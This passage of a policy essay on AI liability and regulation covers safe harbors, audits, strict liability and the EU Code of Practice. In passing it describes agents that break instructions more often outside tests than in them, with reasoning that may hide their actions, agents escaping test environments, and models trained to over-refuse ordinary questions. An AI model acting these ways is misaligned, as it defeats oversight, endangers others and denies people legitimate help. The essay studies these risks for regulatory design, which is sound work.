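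A ban on defeat devices might not help, because the developer may not have built one. The regulator would need something like the road test that caught Volkswagen. It could require developers to compare a random sample of their agents' ordinary work with the test results. In 500 ordinary runs, the agent in this example would break its instructions about ten times, compared with two in 500 tests. The records should include the agent's actions, since its written reasoning may hide what it is doing. This check is only possible once the model is in use, so it can help detect minor misconduct but would come much too late to prevent a catastrophe.

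A pass mark can also worsen results it doesn't measure. American regulators once required child-resistant containers for medicines without testing whether adults could open them. Some adults who struggled with the lids left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. A limit on dangerous answers could similarly lead a developer to train its model to refuse ordinary questions from doctors or security researchers. The container regulators eventually added a test of whether adults could open the lids, and an AI regulator could also measure unnecessary refusals.

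### When the loss is more than the company can pay

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it caused even if it was careful. It works like an outcome standard that a court applies after the harm occurs, with compensation as the penalty. American courts already use it for some abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to add activities to the list.

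Strict liability can also discourage a company from doing too much of something risky. Ramakrishnan describes a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Few judges would let a jury call that negligent, although the extra driving puts more pedestrians at risk. Under strict liability, the driver would have to weigh the view against the cost of a possible accident. A developer would face a similar choice when deciding how many risky experiments to run.

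This incentive weakens once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The chance of that is 2% without special precautions, and the developer can choose among three safety programs. The table shows the expected costs under strict liability. The cost to society is the price of the program plus the expected harm. The developer's cost is calculated the same way, but counts at most $5 billion of the harm from a catastrophe.

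| Safety program | Price ($m) | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to society ($m) | Developer's cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer.

Negligence, which Ramakrishnan prefers for such disasters, would solve only part of the problem. If the developer were sure that a jury would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, it would pay $50 million and face no liability, rather than pay $60 million for the basic program. But negligence can't make the comprehensive program worthwhile for the developer, because that program costs $200 million and the developer expects to lose only $100 million if it does nothing.

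Compulsory insurance could put more money at stake, but only up to the policy limit. For larger losses, a regulator needs the power to require precautions before anything goes wrong.

### When safety plans become paperwork

Governments often fall back on management-based duties when they can't measure the result cheaply and companies vary too much or change too fast for one technical rule. Catastrophic AI risk meets both conditions. Coglianese and Crum recommend this approach for AI and compare it to a leash, which gives a dog room to explore but works only if someone holds it.

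In the late 1990s, the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyze where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and keep records. When it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44. Coglianese and Lazer report that 42 of those 44 had incomplete hazard analyses. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could generally judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good.

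Fish processors got even less scrutiny. The Food and Drug Administration inspected them once a year, and about half the time the product line it had chosen wasn't running, so the inspector could only review the paperwork.

Even so, the plans may have helped. *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, although other changes could have contributed. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides stronger evidence. It used data on just over 31,000 factories to study planning laws that 14 states adopted for toxic chemicals, and found that factories under those laws cut their toxic releases by more than other factories did.

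Companies are more likely to carry out a required plan if it saves them money. Massachusetts requires factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't make them carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans, probably because buying and wasting fewer chemicals is often cheaper. A meat plant has less to gain from safer food, since people who get sick can rarely trace the illness to a particular plant. AI developers are more like the meat plant, because much of the benefit of containing their agents goes to other people.

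A company may also avoid studying a problem if it expects to have to fix whatever it finds. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a company whose study has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves it $1 million, and a 10% chance of finding one that benefits only the public. The regulator would force the company to make the second change, at a cost of $2 million. On average, the company would lose $100,000 by looking, before paying for the study itself. The law therefore has to require the analysis as well as the follow-up, and the regulator needs people who can tell when an analysis has left something out. An auditor who checks only whether an AI developer kept the promises in its safety framework would miss the most common problem at the meat plants.

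An outcome standard can help expose a bad plan. The Department of Agriculture added limits on *Salmonella* to its planning requirements, but in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that these limits exceeded the department's authority because they partly measured contamination that was already on the meat when it reached the plant. An AI law could require a safety plan and ban break-ins, but it should state whether a developer is responsible when its agents escape from a contractor's test environment, as they did at Irregular.

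## Can a safe harbor make a vague duty predictable?

A legislature can also keep an open-ended duty and add a safe harbor for companies that take certain steps. Ohio has offered one for data security since 2018, and several states have enacted or considered something similar for AI. The certainty a safe harbor gives a company depends on what the company has to prove and how clearly the law describes the steps.

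### Four kinds of protection

Suppose a developer isolates its hacking tests from the internet, but an agent gets out anyway and damages another company's computers. The victim sues for negligence. A safe harbor could protect the developer in any of four ways.

| Protection | What the developer must prove | What the victim must prove | Can the victim still win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | That it took the listed steps | No proof of carelessness would help | No |
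| Affirmative defense | That it took the listed steps | Carelessness, causation and loss, as usual | Only if the developer fails to prove its defense |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | That it took the listed steps | That it was careless despite them, plus causation and loss | Yes |
| Reduced penalty | That it took the listed steps | Carelessness, causation and loss, as usual | Yes, but the developer pays less |

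Immunity and an affirmative defense can lead to the same result at different stages. A court can often decide on immunity at the start of a case, but a company usually has to prove an affirmative defense with evidence, after both sides have exchanged documents and hired experts. The company may therefore win and still have large legal bills.

A presumption of reasonable care adds less than it seems to in a negligence case, because the victim already has to prove carelessness. It matters more where the law would otherwise make the company prove it was careful, as EU data protection law does, or where the legislature makes the presumption unusually hard to rebut.

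### Ohio's defense, step by step

Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis (2023), in *Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity*, describe two approaches that states have taken without clear guidance from Congress. Some require "reasonable" cybersecurity, while others, like Ohio, reward companies for investing in recognized security frameworks. Ohio's Data Protection Act, which appears in the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, gives a company an affirmative defense if it:

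1. created, maintained and complied with a written security program
2. designed the program to keep personal information confidential and to protect it against anticipated threats and unauthorized access
3. made the program "reasonably conform" to a recognized framework
4. based the program's scale on the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools.

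Most companies can choose among several frameworks, including NIST's cybersecurity framework, its longer catalogs of security controls, the Center for Internet Security's controls and the ISO 27000 family. A company that already has to follow certain federal security laws, such as HIPAA, can use those instead but must conform to all of their security requirements. A company that relies on the payment card industry's standard must also conform to one of the general frameworks. If a framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

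The defense covers only tort claims, such as negligence, that blame a data breach on a failure to use reasonable security. It doesn't cover claims for breaching a contract or violating a statute, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims*. The FTC could still bring a case over the same breach. A company that ignores the frameworks doesn't automatically break the law, because the act expressly sets no minimum level of security, as the law firm Tucker Ellis notes.

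### Reasonableness comes back in

The act's definition of "reasonably conforms" is circular. A program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework if it "reasonably conforms to the current version" of a framework on the list. A court still has to decide how many gaps a program can have and how serious they can be.

Suppose a company's security program promises to close each departing worker's account within a day. The company closes 499 of 500 accounts on time, and hackers use the one it missed. The company's expert testifies that the program closely followed NIST's framework. The victim's expert testifies that the company didn't "comply with" its own program and that the framework called for a second check. The judge or jury has to choose between them, much as in an ordinary negligence case.

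The act narrows the dispute, because both experts have to argue from the same published document. But some frameworks still leave a lot of room for argument. Hunton Andrews Kurth warns that many of them give general advice and have no formal certification process, so companies may struggle to prove that they conform. A hospital that relies on HIPAA has a further judgment to make, because that law's current encryption rule lets an organization decide that encryption isn't reasonable and appropriate for it.

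The defense also does little to end cases early. IAPP's *Ohio’s Data Protection Act* notes that a judge might have to review hundreds of pages of technical documents to rule on the defense at a motion to dismiss, the usual way to end a weak case before the parties exchange evidence. Mayer Brown's *Ohio's New Cybersecurity Law Creating a Data Breach Safe Harbor* adds that plaintiffs might sue outside Ohio or rely on claims the act doesn't cover.

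Court decisions could clarify what "reasonably conforms" means, but there seem to be very few. Counsel Stack's *Safe harbor requirements* (2026) lists two 2025 cases as related to the defense, *Giddings v. CBIZ* and *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Commission*, though neither court necessarily applied it. Data breach suits can also end before a court reaches the defense. *2025 Ohio 2604* (2025) describes a suit against an Ohio state agency that the trial court dismissed for lack of standing, meaning the plaintiff hadn't shown the kind of injury needed to sue. The trial court called the issue "novel" for Ohio's courts. Companies that follow a framework therefore still have little guidance on how closely they must follow it.

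### Exceptions, discounts and a spending test

Utah and Connecticut generally modeled their 2021 laws on Ohio's, according to Locke Lord (2021), but each made the protection weaker. A company can't use Utah's defense if the breach was caused by a threat it knew about and didn't respond to within a reasonable time (Workplace Privacy Report's *Utah is the 2nd state to create a safe harbor* (2021)). Connecticut only stops courts from awarding punitive damages, so victims can still get compensation. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that Connecticut also excludes gross negligence and gives companies six months instead of a year to adopt a revised framework.

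Iowa's 2023 law replaced Ohio's list of factors with something close to Learned Hand's formula. It requires a company to spend at least as much on its security program as its "maximum probable loss", which is the possible damage from a breach multiplied by the probability of that damage. If a breach could cost $4 million and has a 10% chance of happening, the company must spend at least $400,000. The rule is less definite than it looks, because the company has to estimate the probability and an opposing expert can dispute the estimate.

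Other states limit who can use the protection or what it covers. Oklahoma offers its defense only to hospitals, according to Troutman Pepper's *More Safe Harbor Protections for Navigating Cyber and Privacy Litigation*. Nebraska's 2025 law protects qualifying private organizations from class actions over cybersecurity incidents, as Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* explains. Individual victims can still sue, but few will if each has lost only $50.

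A federal law signed in January 2021 offers health organizations possible leniency instead of a defense. When HHS investigates a violation of HIPAA's security requirements, it must consider whether the organization had "recognized security practices", including those based on NIST's guidance, in place for the previous 12 months. If so, HHS may reduce the fine, end an audit early or ask for less in a settlement. It can't use the absence of these practices as a reason to increase a fine.

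This law covers government penalties, which Ohio's defense doesn't, but it is even less predictable because HHS must consider the practices but doesn't have to give any particular discount. An organization facing a $4 million fine can't tell whether a year of good records would save it $2 million or nothing. With a published schedule, such as 30% off for a year of documented compliance, it could predict the savings much more accurately. Curtiss (2026) argues in *Carrot Beats Stick* for using safe harbors to improve health care cybersecurity.

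### Texas and Colorado

Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, a company avoids liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while it "substantially complies" with the generative AI profile of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognized framework. It can also avoid liability by discovering the violation through testing or outside feedback, without following any framework. Fryc describes the act more broadly, as giving an affirmative defense to companies that comply with NIST's framework or another recognized one.

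The Texas act mostly bans intentional misconduct, such as developing an AI system to encourage self-harm. Its defense therefore gives companies little idea of what reasonable care requires. But it does give them a reason to look for their own violations, something ordinary liability can discourage them from doing.

Colorado's repealed AI Act had both a presumption and a defense. In a case brought by the attorney general, a court would have presumed that a company had taken reasonable care to prevent discrimination if the company met the act's more specific duties, such as keeping documentation and assessing risks. The affirmative defense covered a company that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or a similar framework. The presumption was more predictable because the act itself listed most of what a company had to do to qualify.

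The replacement law seems to keep little or nothing of the presumption of reasonable care or the outside frameworks. It contains no duty of reasonable care, so there is no compliance with that duty to presume. Fryc reports that the working group behind the new law removed outside frameworks from its draft.

Other legislators have copied parts of these laws. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect a developer from product liability if, among other things, it tested and audited its system "consistent with industry best practices". That phrase has the same weakness as Ohio's "reasonably conforms". A bill in Washington would presume that a company complies with the bill if it follows NIST's framework or ISO 42001. ISO 42001 at least allows an outside body to certify a company's management system, but certification doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

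### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

A law could let a private expert body decide in advance whether a company's work is adequate, instead of asking a court to compare that work with a framework. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorize several such bodies. A developer could choose to join one, which would check whether the developer met a "heightened standard of care". In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models. Ball wants the bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) supports a related idea, "regulatory markets", in which private companies develop and provide regulatory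 services.

Certification could give a developer a clear answer before it releases a model, and experts could update their tests faster than a legislature could amend a law. But Ball's proposal wouldn't have protected OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because no customer misused a model.

Ohio's House Bill 628 goes further. Under the bill, the attorney general would license private bodies to verify that AI models keep certain risks at an acceptable level, according to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026). If a verified model then caused personal injury or property damage of a kind the verification covered, courts would presume that the defendant wasn't liable.

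A victim could overcome the bill's rebuttable presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the defendant's misconduct helped cause the injury. The misconduct would have to be on the bill's list, which includes recklessness, misleading the verifier, hiding newly discovered risks and failing to make a correction the verifier had ordered. Ordinary negligence isn't on the list, so the presumption works almost like immunity for it. For example, if a verifier never asked about live monitoring and a developer carelessly did without it, the victim would lose even if every expert agreed that monitoring was necessary.

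The outcome would then depend on the verifier. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and the attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's license if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had verified caused a material harm that the verifier was licensed to prevent. That threat would give verifiers a strong reason to be strict. But if one verifier served four developers, revoking its license could disrupt all four, so an attorney general might prefer to let it correct the problem, as the bill sometimes allows.

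Verifiers also have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. A verifier with four clients who pay equal fees loses a quarter of its income if one leaves for a more lenient competitor. There may also be few good verifiers to choose from. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), business groups opposing an earlier audit bill called today's system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The same analysis quotes Anthropic's proposal for government or pooled funding, which would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer.

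The Ohio House's Technology and Innovation Committee held hearings on the bill in March 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026)). The advocacy group Fathom testified in favor. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the bill to affect very few civil cases at first, so it could take years to find out whether the verifiers were strict enough.

### What California's audit laws require

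On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. The laws regulate auditors but, unlike Illinois's new law, don't require any developer to undergo an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognizes as having expertise in AI risks. A state agency must develop the criteria for choosing them by January 1, 2028. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly doesn't require a developer to hire one or undergo an audit. AB 1405 tells the agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

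Under SB 813, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The clause covers an audit performed under a standard identified through the new law, whether or not the developer passed. Passing gives the developer no immunity, defense or presumption. A developer could use a good report as evidence of care, and a victim could use a bad one as evidence that the developer knew of a problem.

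According to CalMatters Digital Democracy's *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have created a rebuttable presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model. Legislators later removed the presumption, and committee amendments in July 2026 added the "not conclusive" clause. As a result, the law gives developers less certainty than the early version would have, but victims don't lose their claims if an auditor makes a mistake.

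The legislature also relaxed one protection for auditors' independence. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version, according to CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 1405* (2026), bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer the following month may hesitate to write a harsh report. The final law does prohibit audits by anyone with an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

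OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued that California was creating its own audit system before national and international standards were ready (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). More audit requirements may follow. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If California later requires audits, legislators will probably have to decide again whether passing an audit should protect a developer from lawsuits.

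### When doing more doesn't pay

A safe harbor can make companies safer or less safe, depending on what they would have done without it. Suppose a law gives full immunity to any developer that isolates its hacking tests, checks the isolation before each run and monitors the tests live. These steps cost $2 million. For another $3 million, the developer could also have outside experts look for unknown ways out of the test environment.

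With strong enforcement and no safe harbor, the chance that a court makes the developer pay for the harm is 90% if the developer does nothing, 60% if it takes the listed steps and 10% if it does more. With weak enforcement, those chances are 12%, 8% and 4%. All the numbers are invented. The last four columns show the developer's own expected cost.

| Precautions | Price ($m) | Expected harm ($m) | Cost to society ($m) | Strong enforcement, no safe harbor ($m) | Strong enforcement, safe harbor ($m) | Weak enforcement, no safe harbor ($m) | Weak enforcement, safe harbor ($m) |
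|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Listed steps | 2 | 8 | 10 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Listed steps and outside experts | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Under strong enforcement, the developer would hire the outside experts if there were no safe harbor. With the safe harbor, it takes only the listed steps, so expected harm rises from $2 million to $8 million, and victims can't recover any of it. Under weak enforcement, the developer would do nothing without the safe harbor but takes the listed steps to qualify for it, so expected harm falls from $20 million to $8 million. Even the victims are better off on average, because without the safe harbor they would recover only $2.4 million of the $20 million.

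A weaker form of protection can preserve the incentive to do more than the listed steps. If enforcement stayed strong and the law only reduced damages, hiring the experts would still be the developer's cheapest choice as long as the reduction was less than about 35%. If the law instead created a presumption in the developer's favor, hiring the experts would be worthwhile only if victims won more than 37.5% of the time against a developer that took only the listed steps. The presumption in Ohio's AI bill would probably be too hard for victims to overcome that often.

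Safe harbors are therefore most useful where enforcement is weak and many companies neglect basic precautions. That describes small businesses' data security better than frontier AI, where a few large companies already employ safety staff and the worst harms may come from dangers nobody has listed. A safe harbor could still help a frontier developer with a narrow task, such as isolating hacking tests. If the law listed checkable steps instead of asking for reasonable conformity with a framework, the developer could tell in advance whether it qualified.

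A legislature could add Utah's exception for known threats to that safe harbor. A developer whose agents found a way out in May would then lose its protection if it didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time and agents used the same route in July. A court might have to decide what counted as a reasonable time, but only for developers that already had a warning.

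## Can a law point to technical guidance that keeps changing?

Ohio's safe harbor for data security relies on outside frameworks and gives companies a year to adopt each new version. A legislature can also make an outside document part of the duty itself. Engineers can then revise the technical details without waiting for the legislature, but the law has to settle whether their revisions are binding.

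### Fixed editions and open references

American agencies often use incorporation by reference to turn technical standards into law. Bremer (2022) explains that a federal agency identifies a published document, which then becomes binding without its text appearing in the regulation.

A static reference names one edition of the guidance, so everyone can find out what the law requires, but that edition goes out of date. If a law had incorporated the usual password advice of 2008, companies would still have to make people change their passwords periodically, even though researchers found years ago that this didn't help.

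A dynamic reference to a document includes its later editions, so whoever revises the document can change the law. Colorado's repealed AI Act was, as Fryc notes, the first US law to tie businesses' AI risk management programs to outside frameworks. It used a dynamic reference, requiring a program to be reasonable in light of the "latest version" of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 42001 or something similar. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. Colorado's act was about discrimination, so a federal administration opposed to such laws could have influenced what it required.

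### Who is making the law?

The main legal objection to a dynamic reference is that it delegates lawmaking to people the state's voters didn't elect and can't remove. Pennsylvania's highest court accepted that objection in *Protz* (2017). A workers' compensation law required doctors to rate injuries using "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association, a private body. The rating could limit how long a worker collected benefits. The court struck the provision down because the legislature had given the association no instructions about later editions and kept no control over them. The following year, the legislature passed a new version that named a specific edition.

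Rossi (2016), in *Dynamic Incorporation of Federal Law*, finds that many state courts also stop legislatures from adopting future federal law in advance. Rossi thinks a blanket ban goes too far, because an accountable agency could decide how the outside document applies to the public, and courts could review the result for arbitrariness.

A Minnesota court was more flexible in 2023, when it upheld a state regulation that adopted California's car emission limits "as amended". The state's pollution agency had said that it would use those words only for "minor housekeeping updates" and would go through rulemaking again before adopting a major one. The court read the regulation that way, so major changes in California would not automatically apply in Minnesota.

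Federal law gives Congress more freedom than it gives agencies to adopt outside rules that keep changing. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court let Congress apply each state's current criminal law, including later changes, on federal land such as military bases. *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Larkin, 2015) examines a more extreme case, the Lacey Act, which makes it a federal crime to trade in wildlife or plants taken in violation of another country's laws. A foreign government can therefore change what is illegal for an American importer.

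Federal agencies, by contrast, can normally incorporate only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved. A federal AI agency would have to amend its regulation to adopt each new edition, and HHS's revision of its health security rule shows how slow that can be.

A state could avoid most of these problems by letting an agency adopt each new edition after a short public comment period. New York's AI office would be a natural place to try this because it can already make regulations. The agency would still need enough expertise to reject a bad revision.

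### Do people have to buy the law?

Private bodies that write technical standards often sell them. The standard behind the federal rule on infant sling carriers has sold for $51.60, and some pipeline safety standards have cost about $150 each. People could also read them without paying at an office in Washington, D.C.

The leading American case is *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org*. Three standards bodies sued a nonprofit for posting their standards online. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled that copyright law's fair use exception protects free, noncommercial posting of standards that the law has incorporated. The court didn't decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

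The same nonprofit and an Irish group won a similar case in Europe after the European Commission refused to give them copies of four technical standards on toy safety. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the standards were part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose them. The court too left the copyright question open.

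Standards bodies reply that sales pay for their work. ICLE, a law and economics research center, accepts that they can legally enforce their copyrights but is more critical of those that lobby legislatures to adopt a whole standard and then charge people to read it. A frontier developer can easily afford $150, so access matters more to the victims, journalists and smaller companies that want to know what the developer had to do. A law that relied on ISO 42001 would raise this problem because ISO sells its standards, but one that relied on NIST's framework wouldn't, since NIST publishes its AI guidance free.

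### California's list of 20 controls

An official can also use an outside document to explain an open-ended standard without incorporating the document into law. California law requires businesses to protect personal information with "reasonable security procedures and practices". In February 2016, the California Department of Justice, under Attorney General Kamala Harris, published the *California Data Breach Report*, which covered 657 breaches over four years. Fixes had been available for more than a year for nearly all the weaknesses that attackers exploited.

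The report recommended 20 security controls from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, as a minimum for every organization that holds personal information. It said that leaving out any control relevant to an organization's systems "constitutes a lack of reasonable security".

The California Attorney General's report sounds like a rule, and Hogan Lovells' *Reasonable security becomes reasonably clear to the California Attorney General* calls it a "striking effort to regulate-by-report". But the report carries a notice that it should not be treated as legal advice or state policy, so a court could disagree with it. The report could still help the state answer a defendant's claim that it lacked fair notice, much as the FTC's 2007 guidebook did in *Wyndham*.

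Critics thought the list was too demanding. A commentary on JD Supra objects that the 20 controls contain over 100 smaller requirements, and that the Attorney General had turned an "aspirational ceiling" into a minimum. The statement also covers only how a company can fail the standard. A company that implements every control has met the minimum, but the report doesn't establish that its security is reasonable.

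CIS reorganized the list into 18 controls in 2021, and the 2016 statement doesn't specify whether it covers later versions. A company that follows the current list is unlikely to be penalized for not following the old one. This uncertainty matters more when a new version adds a precaution that a company hasn't adopted.

An attorney general could publish a similar statement about AI, for example that a developer shows a lack of reasonable care if it runs hacking tests without isolating them. This would take months rather than years, and the office could revise it after each incident. A short statement about one precaution would also be easier to defend than a list of a hundred.

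### SB 53's reference to best practices

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) ties developers to outside guidance even more loosely. It requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name a document or require a developer to adopt one. A developer could probably comply by explaining why it considers the existing documents unsuitable.

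The clause also doesn't identify who decides what counts as a consensus. Fryc finds the same gap in most bills that refer to outside standards, although one New York bill would let the attorney general designate those standards. With so few frontier developers, an "industry consensus" may be whatever three or four of them do. If they all cut outside testing from four weeks to one, the consensus could become one week.

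The reference has more force once a large developer names a document in its own framework, because SB 53 penalizes the developer for failing to comply with that framework. Like a legislature, the developer has to choose between a static reference to one edition and a dynamic reference to whichever edition is current. If it promises to follow "NIST's latest guidance on testing agents" and NIST adds live monitoring in June, it may have to monitor its tests live from June on, so its lawyers will probably prefer to name one edition.

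### Europe's "state of the art"

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art". The phrase works like a dynamic reference to an entire field, so the law doesn't need amending as methods change, and it doesn't let any single body rewrite the law. But a court can't look up the state of the art in a published document, so both sides would need experts to establish what good evaluators were doing at the time.

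The EU's Code of Practice is meant to make these duties more concrete. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with the duties in Article 55. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, a company that signs it agrees to:

- write a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it
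- define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached
- decide which risks are acceptable, leave a safety margin, and release a model only if its risks are acceptable
- give independent evaluators free access to its models, including versions with the fewest safeguards
- send the AI Office a report explaining its decision before releasing a model.

This requires much more than SB 53 does, because a company that signs the Code must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, although it chooses its own measure of acceptability.

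### What a signature proves

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), Meta refused to sign any of it because it thought the Code could hurt AI innovation in Europe.

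Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties also bind Meta. The Act's text, in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, gives a developer three ways to show that it complies.

| What the developer follows | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| A harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request | The law presumes that the developer complies with the duties the document covers |
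| The Code of Practice | The developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available |
| Neither | The developer must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses |

The Code gives less protection than a harmonised standard because the Act attaches no presumption of conformity to it. Signing it shows only that a company has promised to follow it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will concentrate on checking whether companies that sign up to the Code keep to it. This helps those companies because they know in advance which document officials will use.

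The Code influences even companies that don't adhere to it. They have to report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, and the Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing those measures with the Code's. The Commission also warns that these companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for developers covered by Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

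The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but a new version binds only the companies that sign it. This avoids the delegation problem, because nobody can change a company's commitments without its agreement. However, a company may withdraw its signature at any time, so it could leave if the Code became stricter. The company would still have to comply with Article 55, and the Commission could ask why it had abandoned a measure it once considered workable.

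The reference can still change somewhat. Companies that sign the safety chapter accept that its meaning depends partly on guidance that the AI Office can revise without asking them to sign again.

### When the technical standards are late

The AI Act also sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026. Many are open-ended, including a duty to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies were supposed to supply the detail by April 2025 but missed that deadline.

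The EU then postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, for some systems and August 2, 2028, for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay for hiring tools is sixteen months. Supporting documents are still being released. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments until January 2027 on a template for one of the postponed duties, assessing how a system affects people's fundamental rights.

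The Act's duties did not depend on the technical standards, so a company could have shown in some other way that its system was accurate enough. But companies argued that they couldn't prepare without the details, and lawmakers gave them more time. Relying on unfinished standards can therefore leave a law with no enforceable duty, which is worse than a vague duty.

The duties for general-purpose models avoided this problem even though the Code was also late. It was due on May 2, 2025, and appeared on July 10, but the duties still began on August 2. Article 56 of the Act, as published by activeMind.legal, allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by that date. A company that disliked the draft Code therefore had little to gain from delaying it.

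A legislature could use the same method for any duty that refers to outside guidance. For example, a law could require developers to follow a technical standard on isolating hacking tests, with a short default rule that takes effect on a fixed date if the standard isn't ready.

### Following federal guidance instead of state law

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) shows that the provisions letting developers meet state incident-reporting duties through a federal scheme also cover federal guidance. Under SB 53, California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead.

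Suppose a federal agency publishes voluntary guidance for developers to report incidents within ten days, and California designates that guidance. A developer that declares its intent to follow the guidance and then reports on day twelve has violated California law, even though the guidance isn't binding federally and California's own deadline is fifteen days. The guidance becomes a legal duty only for developers that make this declaration.

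If the federal agency relaxes its deadline to thirty days, the emergency office must revoke the designation because the guidance is no longer equivalent. Until it does, a developer could argue that a report filed on day 29 is on time. The legislature could close this gap by making a designation end automatically whenever the federal document changes, unless the office renews it.

This is close to what Rossi recommends, because a state agency decides whether the federal document is good enough. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to align any new definitions it recommends for terms such as "frontier model" with federal ones, as far as the law's purposes allow.

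So far there has been little federal guidance to follow. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an executive order in June 2026 created only a voluntary program for giving the government early access to models. That program would hardly qualify under SB 53, because early access isn't incident reporting.

### How much influence do AI companies have?

Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the EU's Code (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). But the Code depended on developers' willingness to sign it, which gave them bargaining power that other participants lacked. When the Code was finished, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, recommended it to developers as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

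American developers influence the law differently, because legislators often copy what the companies already do. CSIS compared six state bills and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Copying helps enforcement, since a company can hardly call its own practice impossible, but it does little to make a careless industry more careful.

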